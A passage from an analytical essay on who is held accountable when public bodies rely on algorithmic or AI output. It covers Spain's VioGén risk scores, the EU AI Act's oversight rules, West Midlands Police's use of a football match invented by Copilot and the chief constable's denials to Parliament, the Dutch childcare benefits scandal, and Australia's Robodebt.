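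In practice, fault still matters. Molina Sánchez notes that many Spanish legal scholars oppose liability without fault, and that courts sometimes consider fault without acknowledging it. The Audiencia Nacional called the state's liability direct and objective, but much of its judgment concerned what the police had failed to do. If the police had investigated thoroughly and the victim's husband had still killed her, her family might well have lost. The rule mainly meant that the family didn't have to show which officer was to blame or what that officer had known.

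The court awarded €70,000 to each of the two children and €20,000 to each parent, a little under half of the roughly €376,000 they had claimed. It rejected some of the financial losses and took into account that the police had caused the death only indirectly.

Causation is the weakest part of such claims, because nobody can know whether protection would have worked. Molina Sánchez proposes paying a share of the full damages, equal to the chance of safety that the woman lost. In the 2019 study, further violence was about 2.85 times as common without protection as with it. For a woman who should have been at high risk, the calculation is

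22.4% × 2.85 = 63.8% without protection, and 63.8% − 22.4% = 41.4%.

She would receive 41.4% of full damages, but this seems to underestimate the state's part. Claims are made only after an attack, so the relevant figure is the share of women attacked without protection who would have been safe with it. If protection never provokes an attack, that share is 41.4 / 63.8, or about 65%. It is the same at every risk level and high enough to meet the ordinary "more likely than not" standard. However, the study's unprotected group was small, and its figures are for further violence in general, not killings specifically.

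No criminal or disciplinary proceedings against the officers have been reported. A charge of homicide by gross negligence would have required proof beyond reasonable doubt that their carelessness led to her death, and the court held only that protection could have prevented it. Spanish law obliges a public body that has paid compensation to recover money from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The ministry would have had to open such a case against its own officers after defending their work in court, and there is no report that it did.

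### What EU law requires of the reviewer

Spain's rules on VioGén fall under a broader European duty to keep humans involved. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016), which covers personal data in policing, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorise exceptions but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Spain to pay a €15 million penalty for its delay in adopting the directive.

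The word "solely" leaves a large gap, since one officer's click may take a decision outside the article. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice narrowed a similar gap in the general data protection rules by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lawyer could make the same argument about a police score that officers accept 95% of the time, but the Court has not ruled on such a score.

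The EU's AI Act (2024) goes into more detail. Karayigit and Çelikkaya, in *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice*, describe the EU's general aim as using AI to support human judgment, not replace it. The Act applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" systems, including those police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén does this, but it is less clear whether its fairly simple scoring formula counts as AI under the Act.

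Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, which develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, must build it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Interior Ministry could be both provider and deployer of VioGén.

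Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, such as facial recognition software. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. In Porcha Woodruff's case, by contrast, the second and third reviewers already knew the first one's choice.

But police can be exempt from the two-person rule if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception covers the users most likely to arrest someone on a false match. Even then, Article 26 prohibits police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a biometric search of recorded footage.

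### Who can be fined, and from when

Article 99 allows fines of up to €15 million for breaches of these duties or, for a company, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The fines apply to providers, deployers and other organisations in the supply chain. An officer who reviews scores for a police force is not the deployer, so she cannot be fined under the Act for accepting a bad score. Her employer may discipline her under national law.

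The ministry, as the employer, may not pay a fine either. Article 99 of the EU AI Act lets each country decide how far its public authorities can be fined. Spain already exempts most public bodies from fines under its data protection law. Instead, the regulator declares that they broke the law and can recommend disciplinary action against the people responsible. If Spain took the same approach to AI, the ministry could breach article 26 without paying a fine.

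The rules on penalties have applied since August 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including policing and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Systems that public authorities already use generally have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

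The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help injured people claim damages. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

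This was probably a smaller loss for people in González Escarramán's position than it sounds, because the proposal's introductory text excluded harm from a human decision where the AI had only provided information or advice. The drafters thought such cases were no harder to prove than ordinary ones, since a claimant could trace the harm to a person. They seem to have assumed that there would be a record of what that person saw and did.

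### Can the reviewer actually check the score?

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that duties of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence suggests they do badly. The policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the front-line worker instead of the agency that bought the system or the company that built it.

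Some of VioGén's record supports him. After Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a shoe rack in January 2022, the software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. She won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. When her brother-in-law asked her court-appointed lawyer for help, he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. Her husband killed her seven weeks after the first report. The possibility of human review did not help her, because people deferred to the score.

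Susana Pavlou, who co-wrote an EU report on the system, told the New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility". Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on AI and human decisions, had nearly the opposite concern, that people credit the system for successes and blame its human monitors for failures. Both can be true, because an officer may feel less responsible when she accepts the score and still take the blame afterwards.

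Defenders of human review can reply that people do not simply obey scores. Bail officials in the American experiments rejected many recommendations. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, a Spanish judge says that VioGén is only one of the things she considers, and that she sometimes orders protection for women with low scores. But Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, says in the same article that nobody has systematically studied how the score influences Spanish police or courts.

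A better reply is that officers can check much of what goes into the score. An officer can find out whether a neighbour heard screams or a doctor recorded injuries, even if she cannot tell by looking at the score whether "low" is the right forecast. Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed twelve British criminal investigators, who thought that users should check both the output and any input that might be hard for software to interpret. The interviews did not test whether such checks work. Still, most of the failures in González Escarramán's case involved inputs that officers could check, and Green's argument is weaker for inputs than for the forecast itself.

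The duty to look beyond the software also helped her family, because the Audiencia Nacional used it to explain what the police had done wrong. If the law had treated the score as final, the ministry could have argued that its officers had done everything required of them. A review duty can therefore be useful in court even if it rarely improves the decision, provided the public body must pay compensation when nobody carries it out properly.

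Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works before they rely on it. He does not want them to leave the decision to the algorithm alone. Article 14 requires a design that makes oversight possible, but such a design doesn't prove that officers with 100 cases each will manage it. As with provisional sentences for judges, Spain could have officers record their own view before they see the score, as Agudo suggests. The ministry could then count how often officers had seen a danger that VioGén missed, and how often they dropped that view after seeing the score.

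## England: a police chief and an invented football match

No penalty has been reported for the Spanish officers who misjudged the danger to Stefany González Escarramán. In England, Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, retired on 16 January 2026, less than three months after his force cited a football match that never took place. He had twice told MPs that the match did not come from AI, but it had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot for office work.

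His force had recommended keeping supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a game against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025.

### From a Copilot search to a police report

In a letter to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, Guildford (2026) traced the error to 5 September 2025. That day the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The results were emailed to the silver commander, the officer who plans the tactics for an event, and he noted them in his plan. The intelligence manager repeated them on 17 September at a meeting of the officers in charge. The match appeared in a written report dated 23 October.

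According to that report, Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, so anyone could have found the mistake by looking up the result. Police had found nothing about Maccabi's real visits in the national football policing system, which records trouble at matches. At a hearing in January (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026), the MP Paul Kohler asked why the force had not concluded from this that there had been no incidents.

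The report contained other errors. Sir Andy Cooke, who reviewed how well police forces work as chief inspector of constabulary, listed eight in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026). Most concerned violence around a 2024 match between Maccabi and Ajax in Amsterdam.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
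| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| 500 to 600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Dutch reports mentioned one assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |

Copilot did not produce all of this. Guildford told MPs that the figure of 5,000 was a "professional assumption" by the silver commander. But the Home Affairs Committee found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that confidential evidence indicated some of the main claims about Amsterdam began with a Copilot query. A chief inspector had also discussed Amsterdam with Dutch commanders by video. Nobody recorded the call, and he did not keep his handwritten notes after writing them up in an email eight days later. Without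 a recording or the original notes, it is hard to separate the chatbot's inventions from human misunderstanding and exaggeration.

### Who checked the report and who decided

The silver commander wrote the report and, according to Cooke, had approval from the most senior level of the force. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare it, and some of the material had never passed through the force's intelligence structure. The report went to Birmingham's safety advisory group, where the council, the police and other bodies discuss the risks of an event.

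The group only gives advice. Birmingham City Council, which issues the ground's safety certificate, was formally responsible for the ban. Simon Foster, the elected police and crime commissioner who oversaw the force, stressed that the ban was "not a decision of West Midlands Police". But according to Vaz, in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told MPs that the chief constable had taken the final decision on what the police would recommend.

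The invented match did not cause the original ban. The group agreed to the ban on 16 October, before it considered the written report, and that day's police briefing did not mention West Ham. But a police letter of 10 October had already given the group's chair inaccurate claims about Amsterdam, some from an AI search. On 24 October the group reconsidered the whole question, this time with the written report, and upheld the ban.

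The force also had good reasons to worry about the match. In early September it had received intelligence, which it rated as high-confidence, that some local people planned to arm themselves against Maccabi supporters. The advisory group might well have recommended a ban without Copilot. Cooke thought confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the danger from the visitors, but found no evidence of antisemitism or political interference in its recommendation. The committee was less sure that politics had played no part, partly because councillors who had campaigned against the match sat on the advisory group.

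The council has faced the mildest consequences, although it formally made the decision. The committee criticised the advisory group for accepting the police recommendation on very little evidence and asking for a better justification afterwards. It recommended barring elected politicians from such groups, and wanted a government review to consider whether the groups need more guidance on challenging the evidence they receive. The council could have checked the police account of events in Amsterdam, which were a matter of public record, although it could reasonably reply that it needs to trust the police about threats.

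### What Guildford told Parliament

On 1 December 2025 Guildford admitted to the committee that the reference to the West Ham match was wrong and blamed "social media scraping". According to the UK Parliament transcript, Kohler asked whether the force had done an AI search, and Guildford answered "not at all". On 6 January he told the committee "We do not use AI" and attributed the error to one officer's Google search. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, sitting beside him, also denied that the force had used AI.

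Guildford had told Cooke's inspectors the same thing. Another interviewee told them the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford wrote that he learned of Copilot's use on 9 January, and he sent the committee a correction three days later. An officer had indeed searched Google, but the intelligence manager had also used Copilot.

The committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the second hearing. But other people in the force knew by then, and he had five weeks after Kohler's first question to find out. The committee called this "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

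His claim that the force did not use AI was also too broad. The JC found minutes of an earlier meeting at which an assistant chief constable said the force had already written a policy on who could use Copilot and for what. The committee saw evidence that the search for the match was unauthorised. If so, someone broke an existing rule, but the rule did not lead anyone to check the result.

### The limits of the Home Secretary's power

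On 14 January, the day Cooke's findings came out, Mahmood (2026) told the Commons she no longer had confidence in Guildford. She believed no Home Secretary had made such a statement in over 20 years. She could not dismiss him, because Parliament had removed that power in 2011 and left it to police and crime commissioners.

A commissioner who has lost confidence in a chief constable must give reasons, listen to the chief constable's reply, and consider the views of the chief inspector and a local panel before forcing the chief constable out. The courts can review the decision. In 2016 the commissioner for South Yorkshire forced out his chief constable, David Crompton, over a press statement about the Hillsborough football disaster. The High Court ruled the next year that the decision was unlawful.

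Guildford retired two days after Mahmood's statement, so Foster never had to test his case against him. The committee thought Foster had put defending Guildford ahead of holding him to account until new information made the defence impossible. Guildford received £57,800 on his departure, according to the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure Over Maccabi Tel Aviv* (2026). The JC reported that his temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended the use of Copilot and announced training for the force.

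In *Home Secretary to introduce power to sack chief constables* (2026), the government promised to restore Home Secretaries' power to remove chief constables on performance grounds. This would make removal quicker, and the Home Secretary would answer to Parliament for how she used the power. It would also make chief constables more dependent on national politicians. Mahmood and the Prime Minister had publicly opposed this ban on the day the advisory group agreed to it, so a future Home Secretary could be judging a chief constable whose advice she had already rejected.

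### Discipline after retirement

On the day Guildford retired, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, said its interest in him "does not end" there (IOPC, 2026). It opened an investigation that month.

The two main levels of English police discipline are misconduct, a breach of professional standards serious enough to justify disciplinary action, and gross misconduct, a breach serious enough to justify dismissal. The civil standard of proof applies. Because officers must carry out their duties diligently, carelessness can be a breach.

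Until 2017, an officer could usually escape a hearing by retiring. A gross misconduct case can now continue if the allegation surfaces before the officer leaves or within twelve months afterwards, and later in exceptional cases. The panel can find that it would have dismissed the officer, and the officer's name goes on a list of people police forces may not employ. The panel cannot impose a fine or cut the officer's pension. Pension forfeiture requires a criminal conviction connected with the officer's service, so the main penalty for someone at the end of a career is probably the public finding.

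On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people.

| Person | Alleged failure | Possible level |
|---|---|---|
| Guildford | Did not ensure proper scrutiny of the report | Gross misconduct |
| Senior officer who led work on the report | Did not ensure that it was accurate, and may have presented some information unfairly | Gross misconduct |
| Staff member who researched the match | Took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings | Gross misconduct |
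| Senior officer who oversaw the operation | Lacked diligence, and impartiality towards Maccabi fans | Misconduct |
| Another senior officer | Oversaw the report poorly and lacked balance | Misconduct |

These are allegations, and the IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings might not follow. No outcome has been reported since. If either of the last two officers retired, that officer's case would normally end unless the IOPC raised it to gross misconduct.

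The staff member could lose their job over a search done early in the planning. O'Hara told MPs that online research is good practice, and that the force still expected to admit the Maccabi fans when the false match first came up. The silver commander and his superiors had much longer to check the result, and they knew how the force would use it. But besides investigating the search, the IOPC alleges that the staff member failed to stop a bad result from spreading, which is a more serious criticism.

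### Misconduct in public office

England also has a criminal offence for serious abuses of an official position. The Court of Appeal defined it in *Attorney General's Reference (No 3 of 2003)*, a case about police officers who had failed to help a man dying on the floor of a police station in Hull. Prosecutors must prove that:

1. the defendant was a public officer acting as such;
2. the defendant wilfully neglected a duty or wilfully misbehaved;
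3. the conduct was bad enough to amount to an abuse of the public's trust; and
4. the defendant had no reasonable excuse or justification.

The maximum sentence is life in prison, but the threshold is high. "Wilfully" means the officer knew the conduct was wrong or was reckless about it, and the court held that even a serious mistake is not enough. The conduct in *R v Dytham* (1979) was much worse than failing to check a report. A uniformed constable watched a man being beaten to death outside a club, then told a bystander he was going off duty.

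An officer who believed Copilot's answer and passed it on would have a good defence, even if the belief was foolish. Guildford could rely on the committee's finding that nobody had told him the truth. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against someone who deliberately let a chief constable give MPs false information, but there is no evidence that anyone did so. The IOPC has announced only a conduct investigation.

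### The error and the false account of it

Guildford's denials were easier to disprove than the police report. MPs had both denials on record, and one witness and a few emails were enough to contradict them. Cooke's team needed about 200 documents and 20 interviews to assess the report, and still could not establish what the Dutch commanders had said. The denials also hurt Guildford politically by making it harder for him to present himself as the person who would put things right. They were only one item in Mahmood's statement, which dealt mostly with the poor intelligence and the force's failure to consult Birmingham's Jewish community.

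The disciplinary allegation against Guildford that the IOPC published in August concerns his oversight of the report, not his answers to MPs. The IOPC has not explained why. One obstacle to disciplining him over those answers is the Bill of Rights 1689, which bars courts and other bodies outside Parliament from questioning what MPs or witnesses say in its proceedings. It would not protect what Guildford told Cooke's inspectors, but a charge of dishonesty over that, unlike a charge of carelessness over the report, would have to overcome his explanation that he believed what his staff had told him.

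Parliament can punish a witness who deliberately misleads a committee, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666, and this committee found no intent to mislead. A court has more power over the people who appear before it, and the judges in *Ayinde* thought that falsely denying the use of AI could be contempt of court.

The false account was therefore easier to expose, while the careless report has so far been easier to pursue through formal proceedings.

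### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

In September 2025 ministers introduced a Bill to deal with officials who mislead people after something has gone wrong. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 stadium disaster in Sheffield that killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. In 2021 two retired officers and a former police solicitor were tried for altering officers' statements. The trial collapsed because the judge held that the statements were for a public inquiry, which was not a court of law, so changing them could not pervert the course of justice.

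The Bill would create a duty of candour, requiring officials to be open and truthful with inquiries and investigations. Breaching it intentionally or recklessly would be a crime. So would misleading the public intentionally or recklessly, if the conduct was seriously improper. As introduced, the Bill set a maximum of two years in prison for each offence. It would also replace the offence of misconduct in public office with two narrower ones, one for seriously improper use of an office to gain a benefit or cause harm, and the other for failing in a duty to prevent death or serious injury.

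The Commons passed the Bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, after a long dispute over how it would apply to the intelligence services. In *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, Lawless (2026) expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks, but it was still not law in early December. ExecProsec's petition to bring MPs and peers under the same duties, *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, gives 7 December as the date of the next vote.

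Even if the Bill had been in force, Guildford would probably not have committed an offence under it. The duty of candour was designed mainly for public inquiries and inquests, and it probably would not cover a committee hearing or an inspection like Cooke's. The offence of misleading the public could apply to press statements, and Cooke did find that the force's communications about the ban were unbalanced. But he put this down to carelessness, and the offence requires at least recklessness. The invented match falls outside the Bill for the same reason, since nobody appears to have suspected it was false when the report went to the council.

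The Bill could make more difference to the people who knew about Copilot before Guildford did. If a public inquiry had been examining the ban, they would have had a personal legal duty to be open with the inquiry, and would have risked breaching it by letting their chief give the wrong answer. The person in charge of a public body would also have to take reasonable steps to make sure the body complied. A chief constable who repeated his staff's explanation without checking it might breach this second duty, though he would commit a crime only if he was at least reckless.

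## The Netherlands and Australia: officials behind automated benefit decisions

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In January 2021, prosecutors saw no reason to examine the individual files. An appeal court later found a reasonable suspicion that the authority had committed a crime, but refused to order a prosecution.

### How the tax authority chose families to check

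The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for parents on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount later, so some parents have to repay money. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to choose which claims its staff should check. According to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), the model was a self-learning algorithm that used dozens of indicators to estimate whether a claim might contain an error. One indicator was whether the parent had Dutch nationality, and parents without it were more likely to be checked. A 2022 analysis found that the highest risk scores went to people with low incomes, single parents and people of other nationalities, according to a question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

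A civil servant then reviewed the claim by hand but could not see what information had produced the score, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Unlike a Spanish officer, who can at least check the answers behind a VioGén score, the Dutch reviewer knew only that the model had rated the claim as risky and had to look for a fault. Claims often had one, and a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share of the cost was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid.

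The authority suspended payments as soon as the model selected a family. Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim often got no answer, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Some families lost their homes, and some couples divorced. If a parent labelled as a fraudster owed more than €3,000, officials automatically added a finding of "intent or gross negligence", which ruled out paying in instalments. The authority inferred these parents' state of mind from the size of their debt, whereas prosecutors later wanted concrete evidence of what officials had been thinking.

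The model was only part of the scandal. In the best-known group of cases, an anti-fraud team acted without an algorithm, stopping payments to parents because it had suspicions about the childminding agency they used. The criminal case was mostly about this kind of group action.

### Why prosecutors did not investigate

In May 2020 Hendrik Jan Biemond, a lawyer advising the finance ministry, concluded that its ministers had a duty to report two possible offences by their own staff, and they did so the same day. One was *knevelarij*, roughly extortion by an official, which carries up to six years in prison. An official commits it by demanding money for the public purse, or withholding it from a payment, while knowing that it is not owed. The other was intentional racial discrimination by staff in the course of their work.

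Prosecutors explained their refusal in a twenty-page letter, the Openbaar Ministerie's *Beslissing op uw aangifte van 19 mei 2020* (2021). They reasoned that stopping a benefit could not be extortion, because the state owed the money to the parents and officials had not pretended otherwise. Demands for repayment came closer to the offence. But until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, had read the law as requiring full repayment even after small mistakes. This harsh reading gave the officials a defence, because prosecutors accepted that officials who followed it could not have known that the parents owed nothing.

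On discrimination, the prosecutors looked at searches for all claimants with Ghanaian, Romanian or Bulgarian nationality. The Bulgarian search found 363 people. Officials demanded documents from 246 of them and stopped 77 benefits. The prosecutors accepted that such searches indirectly singled people out by race. But they thought that being more likely to be checked harmed nobody's rights, because they saw no sign that officials then judged foreign parents more strictly.

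This argument is weak when small mistakes have large consequences. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents claim the benefit, and a fifth of each group made a minor paperwork error. If the authority checks 5% of the Dutch parents and 15% of the foreign parents, and treats every file it checks alike, 10 Dutch parents and 30 foreign parents lose their benefit.

### The immunity of the Dutch state

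The prosecutors added that they could not have brought charges anyway. In 1994 the Dutch Supreme Court ended a prosecution of the state over kerosene that polluted the soil at Volkel air base. It reasoned that the state acts in the general interest and that ministers answer to parliament for what it does.

Two years later, in a case about the pollution of a lake, the Pikmeer, the court extended this protection to officials who ordered or directed the act of an immune public body. In 1998 it narrowed the immunity of municipalities to tasks that only government can perform, but the state stayed fully immune. In 2012 an appeal court considered ministry officials accused of understating the amount of asbestos on a ship, the *Otapan*, in an official notification. It held that they shared the state's immunity because they had acted within their task, believed they were serving the public interest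 and sought no personal gain.

A Dutch parent can claim compensation from the state, but the official who made the decision is usually safe from prosecution. This is almost the reverse of American qualified immunity, which blocks damages but not prosecution. Lawmakers tried to abolish the state's immunity after an expert committee recommended a change in 2002, but the Senate rejected the bill in 2015, partly because it thought parliament should hold the state to account.

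The prosecutors applied the *Otapan* test and found no sign that any tax official had acted for personal gain. They decided not to request the thousands of individual files, partly because the officials had acted collectively.

### The victims' challenge

Dutch law lets victims ask an appeal court to order a prosecution. Several did, and the court refused on 13 July 2022. Van Rij and De Vries (2022), in *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën*, told parliament that the court had found a reasonable suspicion of discrimination by the tax authority between November 2013 and 2019, which was further than the prosecutors had gone. Immunity prevented a prosecution, and the time limit had also passed for anything before 2016. The victims could not appeal the ruling.

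According to the tax news site Taxence, the court thought the authority had behaved so badly that it violated basic principles of the rule of law, but did not consider that enough to depart from settled case law in this type of proceeding. The court also held that the officials were entitled to believe they were serving the public interest, because politicians wanted a crackdown on fraud and the administrative courts had long upheld the harsh approach.

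Pieter Omtzigt, an MP who helped to expose the scandal, objected to the state's arguing against the victims in the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2023). Ministers had reported possible crimes, but the state's lawyer then told the court that there was no suspicion of any. Omtzigt added that the victims had to argue their case without their complete files, which the tax authority held.

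### Fines, discipline and resignations

The data protection regulator fined the finance minister as head of the ministry, not any official personally. The 2021 fine was €2.75 million, including €1 million for using nationality in the risk model. A second fine, of €3.7 million, was for a blacklist of 270,000 people suspected of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The tax publisher Nextens pointed out that the government was in effect fining itself.

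The fines were also small beside the compensation. By June 2021 the state had paid 19,000 parents at least €30,000 each, or at least €570 million, and the two fines came to little more than 1% of that. The regulator's investigation probably mattered more than its fines, because the appeal court relied on it to find a suspicion of discrimination. The regulator later demanded a plan for testing the tax authority's selection tools, which arrived on the last permitted day, 1 December 2025, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

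Discipline seems to have done very little to hold officials accountable. DutchNews.nl's *Civil servants ‘promised immunity from disciplinary action’ over childcare scandal* (2020), citing the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, reported that a former head of the tax authority agreed that three senior employees would not face disciplinary action if they cooperated with an internal inquiry. In May 2022, DutchNews.nl (2022) reported that nobody had been dismissed.

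The courts had justified the state's immunity by saying that ministers answer to parliament. Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, resigned in December 2019. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an "unprecedented injustice". But the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker, won the election that March and formed another government. Eighty-seven victims filed a criminal complaint against Rutte and five other current or former ministers, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021). Only the government or the lower house can order such a prosecution, and none of the six has stood trial.

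### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also demanded repayment from people who often owed nothing, but it used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The government took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and assumed she had earned that amount every fortnight. If she had told the benefits agency that she earned less for any fortnight, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

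Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Her yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If people who earn that much get no benefit, the system calculates that she was overpaid 13 × A$500 = A$6,500. She owes nothing, but she has to prove it, perhaps with payslips from years before.

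Anyone could have foreseen this averaging mistake with simple arithmetic, so Matthias's argument that nobody can predict what a learning machine will do does not apply here. The scheme also removed most of the human checking that had previously caught the mistake. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based only on averaging was unlawful.

The Australian government later refunded or cancelled about A$1.8 billion in debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he called Robodebt a massive failure of public administration, but doubted that the victims could prove that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, then uncovered much more about what officials had known. The victims reopened their case, alleging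 misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that requires officials to have known they were acting unlawfully or been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million from public funds, subject to court approval. That is more than four times the first settlement, and much of the difference presumably reflects the better evidence of fault.

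### The search for culpable officials in Australia

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 and referred several people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. The public service commissioner investigated sixteen current and former officials and found in 2024 that twelve had broken the service's code of conduct. He named only two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, both former heads of the Department of Human Services. Campbell's breaches included failing to make sure the scheme was lawful. Leon's included misrepresenting the legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. Leon replied that she had sought definitive legal advice and ended the use of averaging.

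Both women had already left the service, so the commissioner could not penalise them. Officials who still worked there received penalties such as fines and demotions, but none of them lost their jobs.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission also received referrals about six people. In June 2024 it declined to investigate, because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and an investigation "would not add value in the public interest", according to The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). After hundreds of people complained, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, as Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains. The commission reversed its decision and began an investigation in April 2025.

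The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of the six people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials of another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of that other department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who first took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

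The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Witnesses before the commission must answer questions even if they incriminate themselves, and in return prosecutors generally cannot use the answers against them. The commission thought there was too little other evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent MP, welcomed a rare moment of accountability but thought many people would struggle to reconcile the lack of criminal referrals with the harm. The commission's choice is understandable, since the public might never have learned what the two officials did if they could have stayed silent. The reported Dutch promise not to discipline three employees was a similar trade, made less openly and apparently for much less information.

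### The six questions compared

| Question | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who formally decided? | Tax authority staff, for whom the finance minister answers to parliament | The Department of Human Services, often with no caseworker checking the debt |
| What duty did they have? | To review each selected claim by hand | To claim only debts that existed in law |
| What record exists? | Reviewers saw no reasons for the score, and victims lacked their full files | Thousands of documents that the Royal Commission obtained |
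| Who could act? | Prosecutors, who refused; the data protection regulator; parliament | The public service commissioner, the anti-corruption commission, and victims through a class action |
| What fault mattered? | Intent for the main offences, and personal gain to overcome immunity | Breach of the code for discipline, and an intention to mislead in the two corruption findings |
| Who paid? | The state | The state |

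Australia established far more about individual officials than the Netherlands did, mainly because its inquiries could compel testimony and reviewed the documents person by person. The Dutch parliamentary inquiry also questioned officials under oath, but it examined how the whole system failed and did not refer named people for punishment.

### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew little, while blaming everyone equally lets the worst offenders escape the greater blame they deserve. Thompson wanted to judge each official by what they contributed and knew.

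Criminal law works in much the same way, which makes it hard to prosecute people when a process is divided among them. In the Dutch case, whoever put nationality into the model did not reclaim any money. Managers chose a harsh policy but did not decide individual claims. The caseworker who demanded €20,000 from a family made the decision that hurt them, but didn't know why the model had selected them and was applying the law as the courts then read it. Together, these people may have known enough to see that the system was discriminatory and unjust. But to convict one of them, a prosecutor has to prove that this person both committed the act and had the guilty knowledge, and cannot count what colleagues knew.

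Some legal systems avoid the problem by prosecuting the organisation. Dutch law allows this for companies but not for the tax authority, which is covered by the state's immunity. The *Pikmeer* rule then protects the managers who directed the policy. The people it doesn't protect are mostly those who personally carried out every part of an offence, and they were probably the junior staff who knew the least.

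This difficulty largely did not arise in the two Australian corruption findings. Each concerned one person who misled a particular audience, so the commission did not have to work out who had caused hundreds of thousands of false debts. But neither finding was for operating the unlawful scheme, which caused most of the harm.

### What senior officials knew

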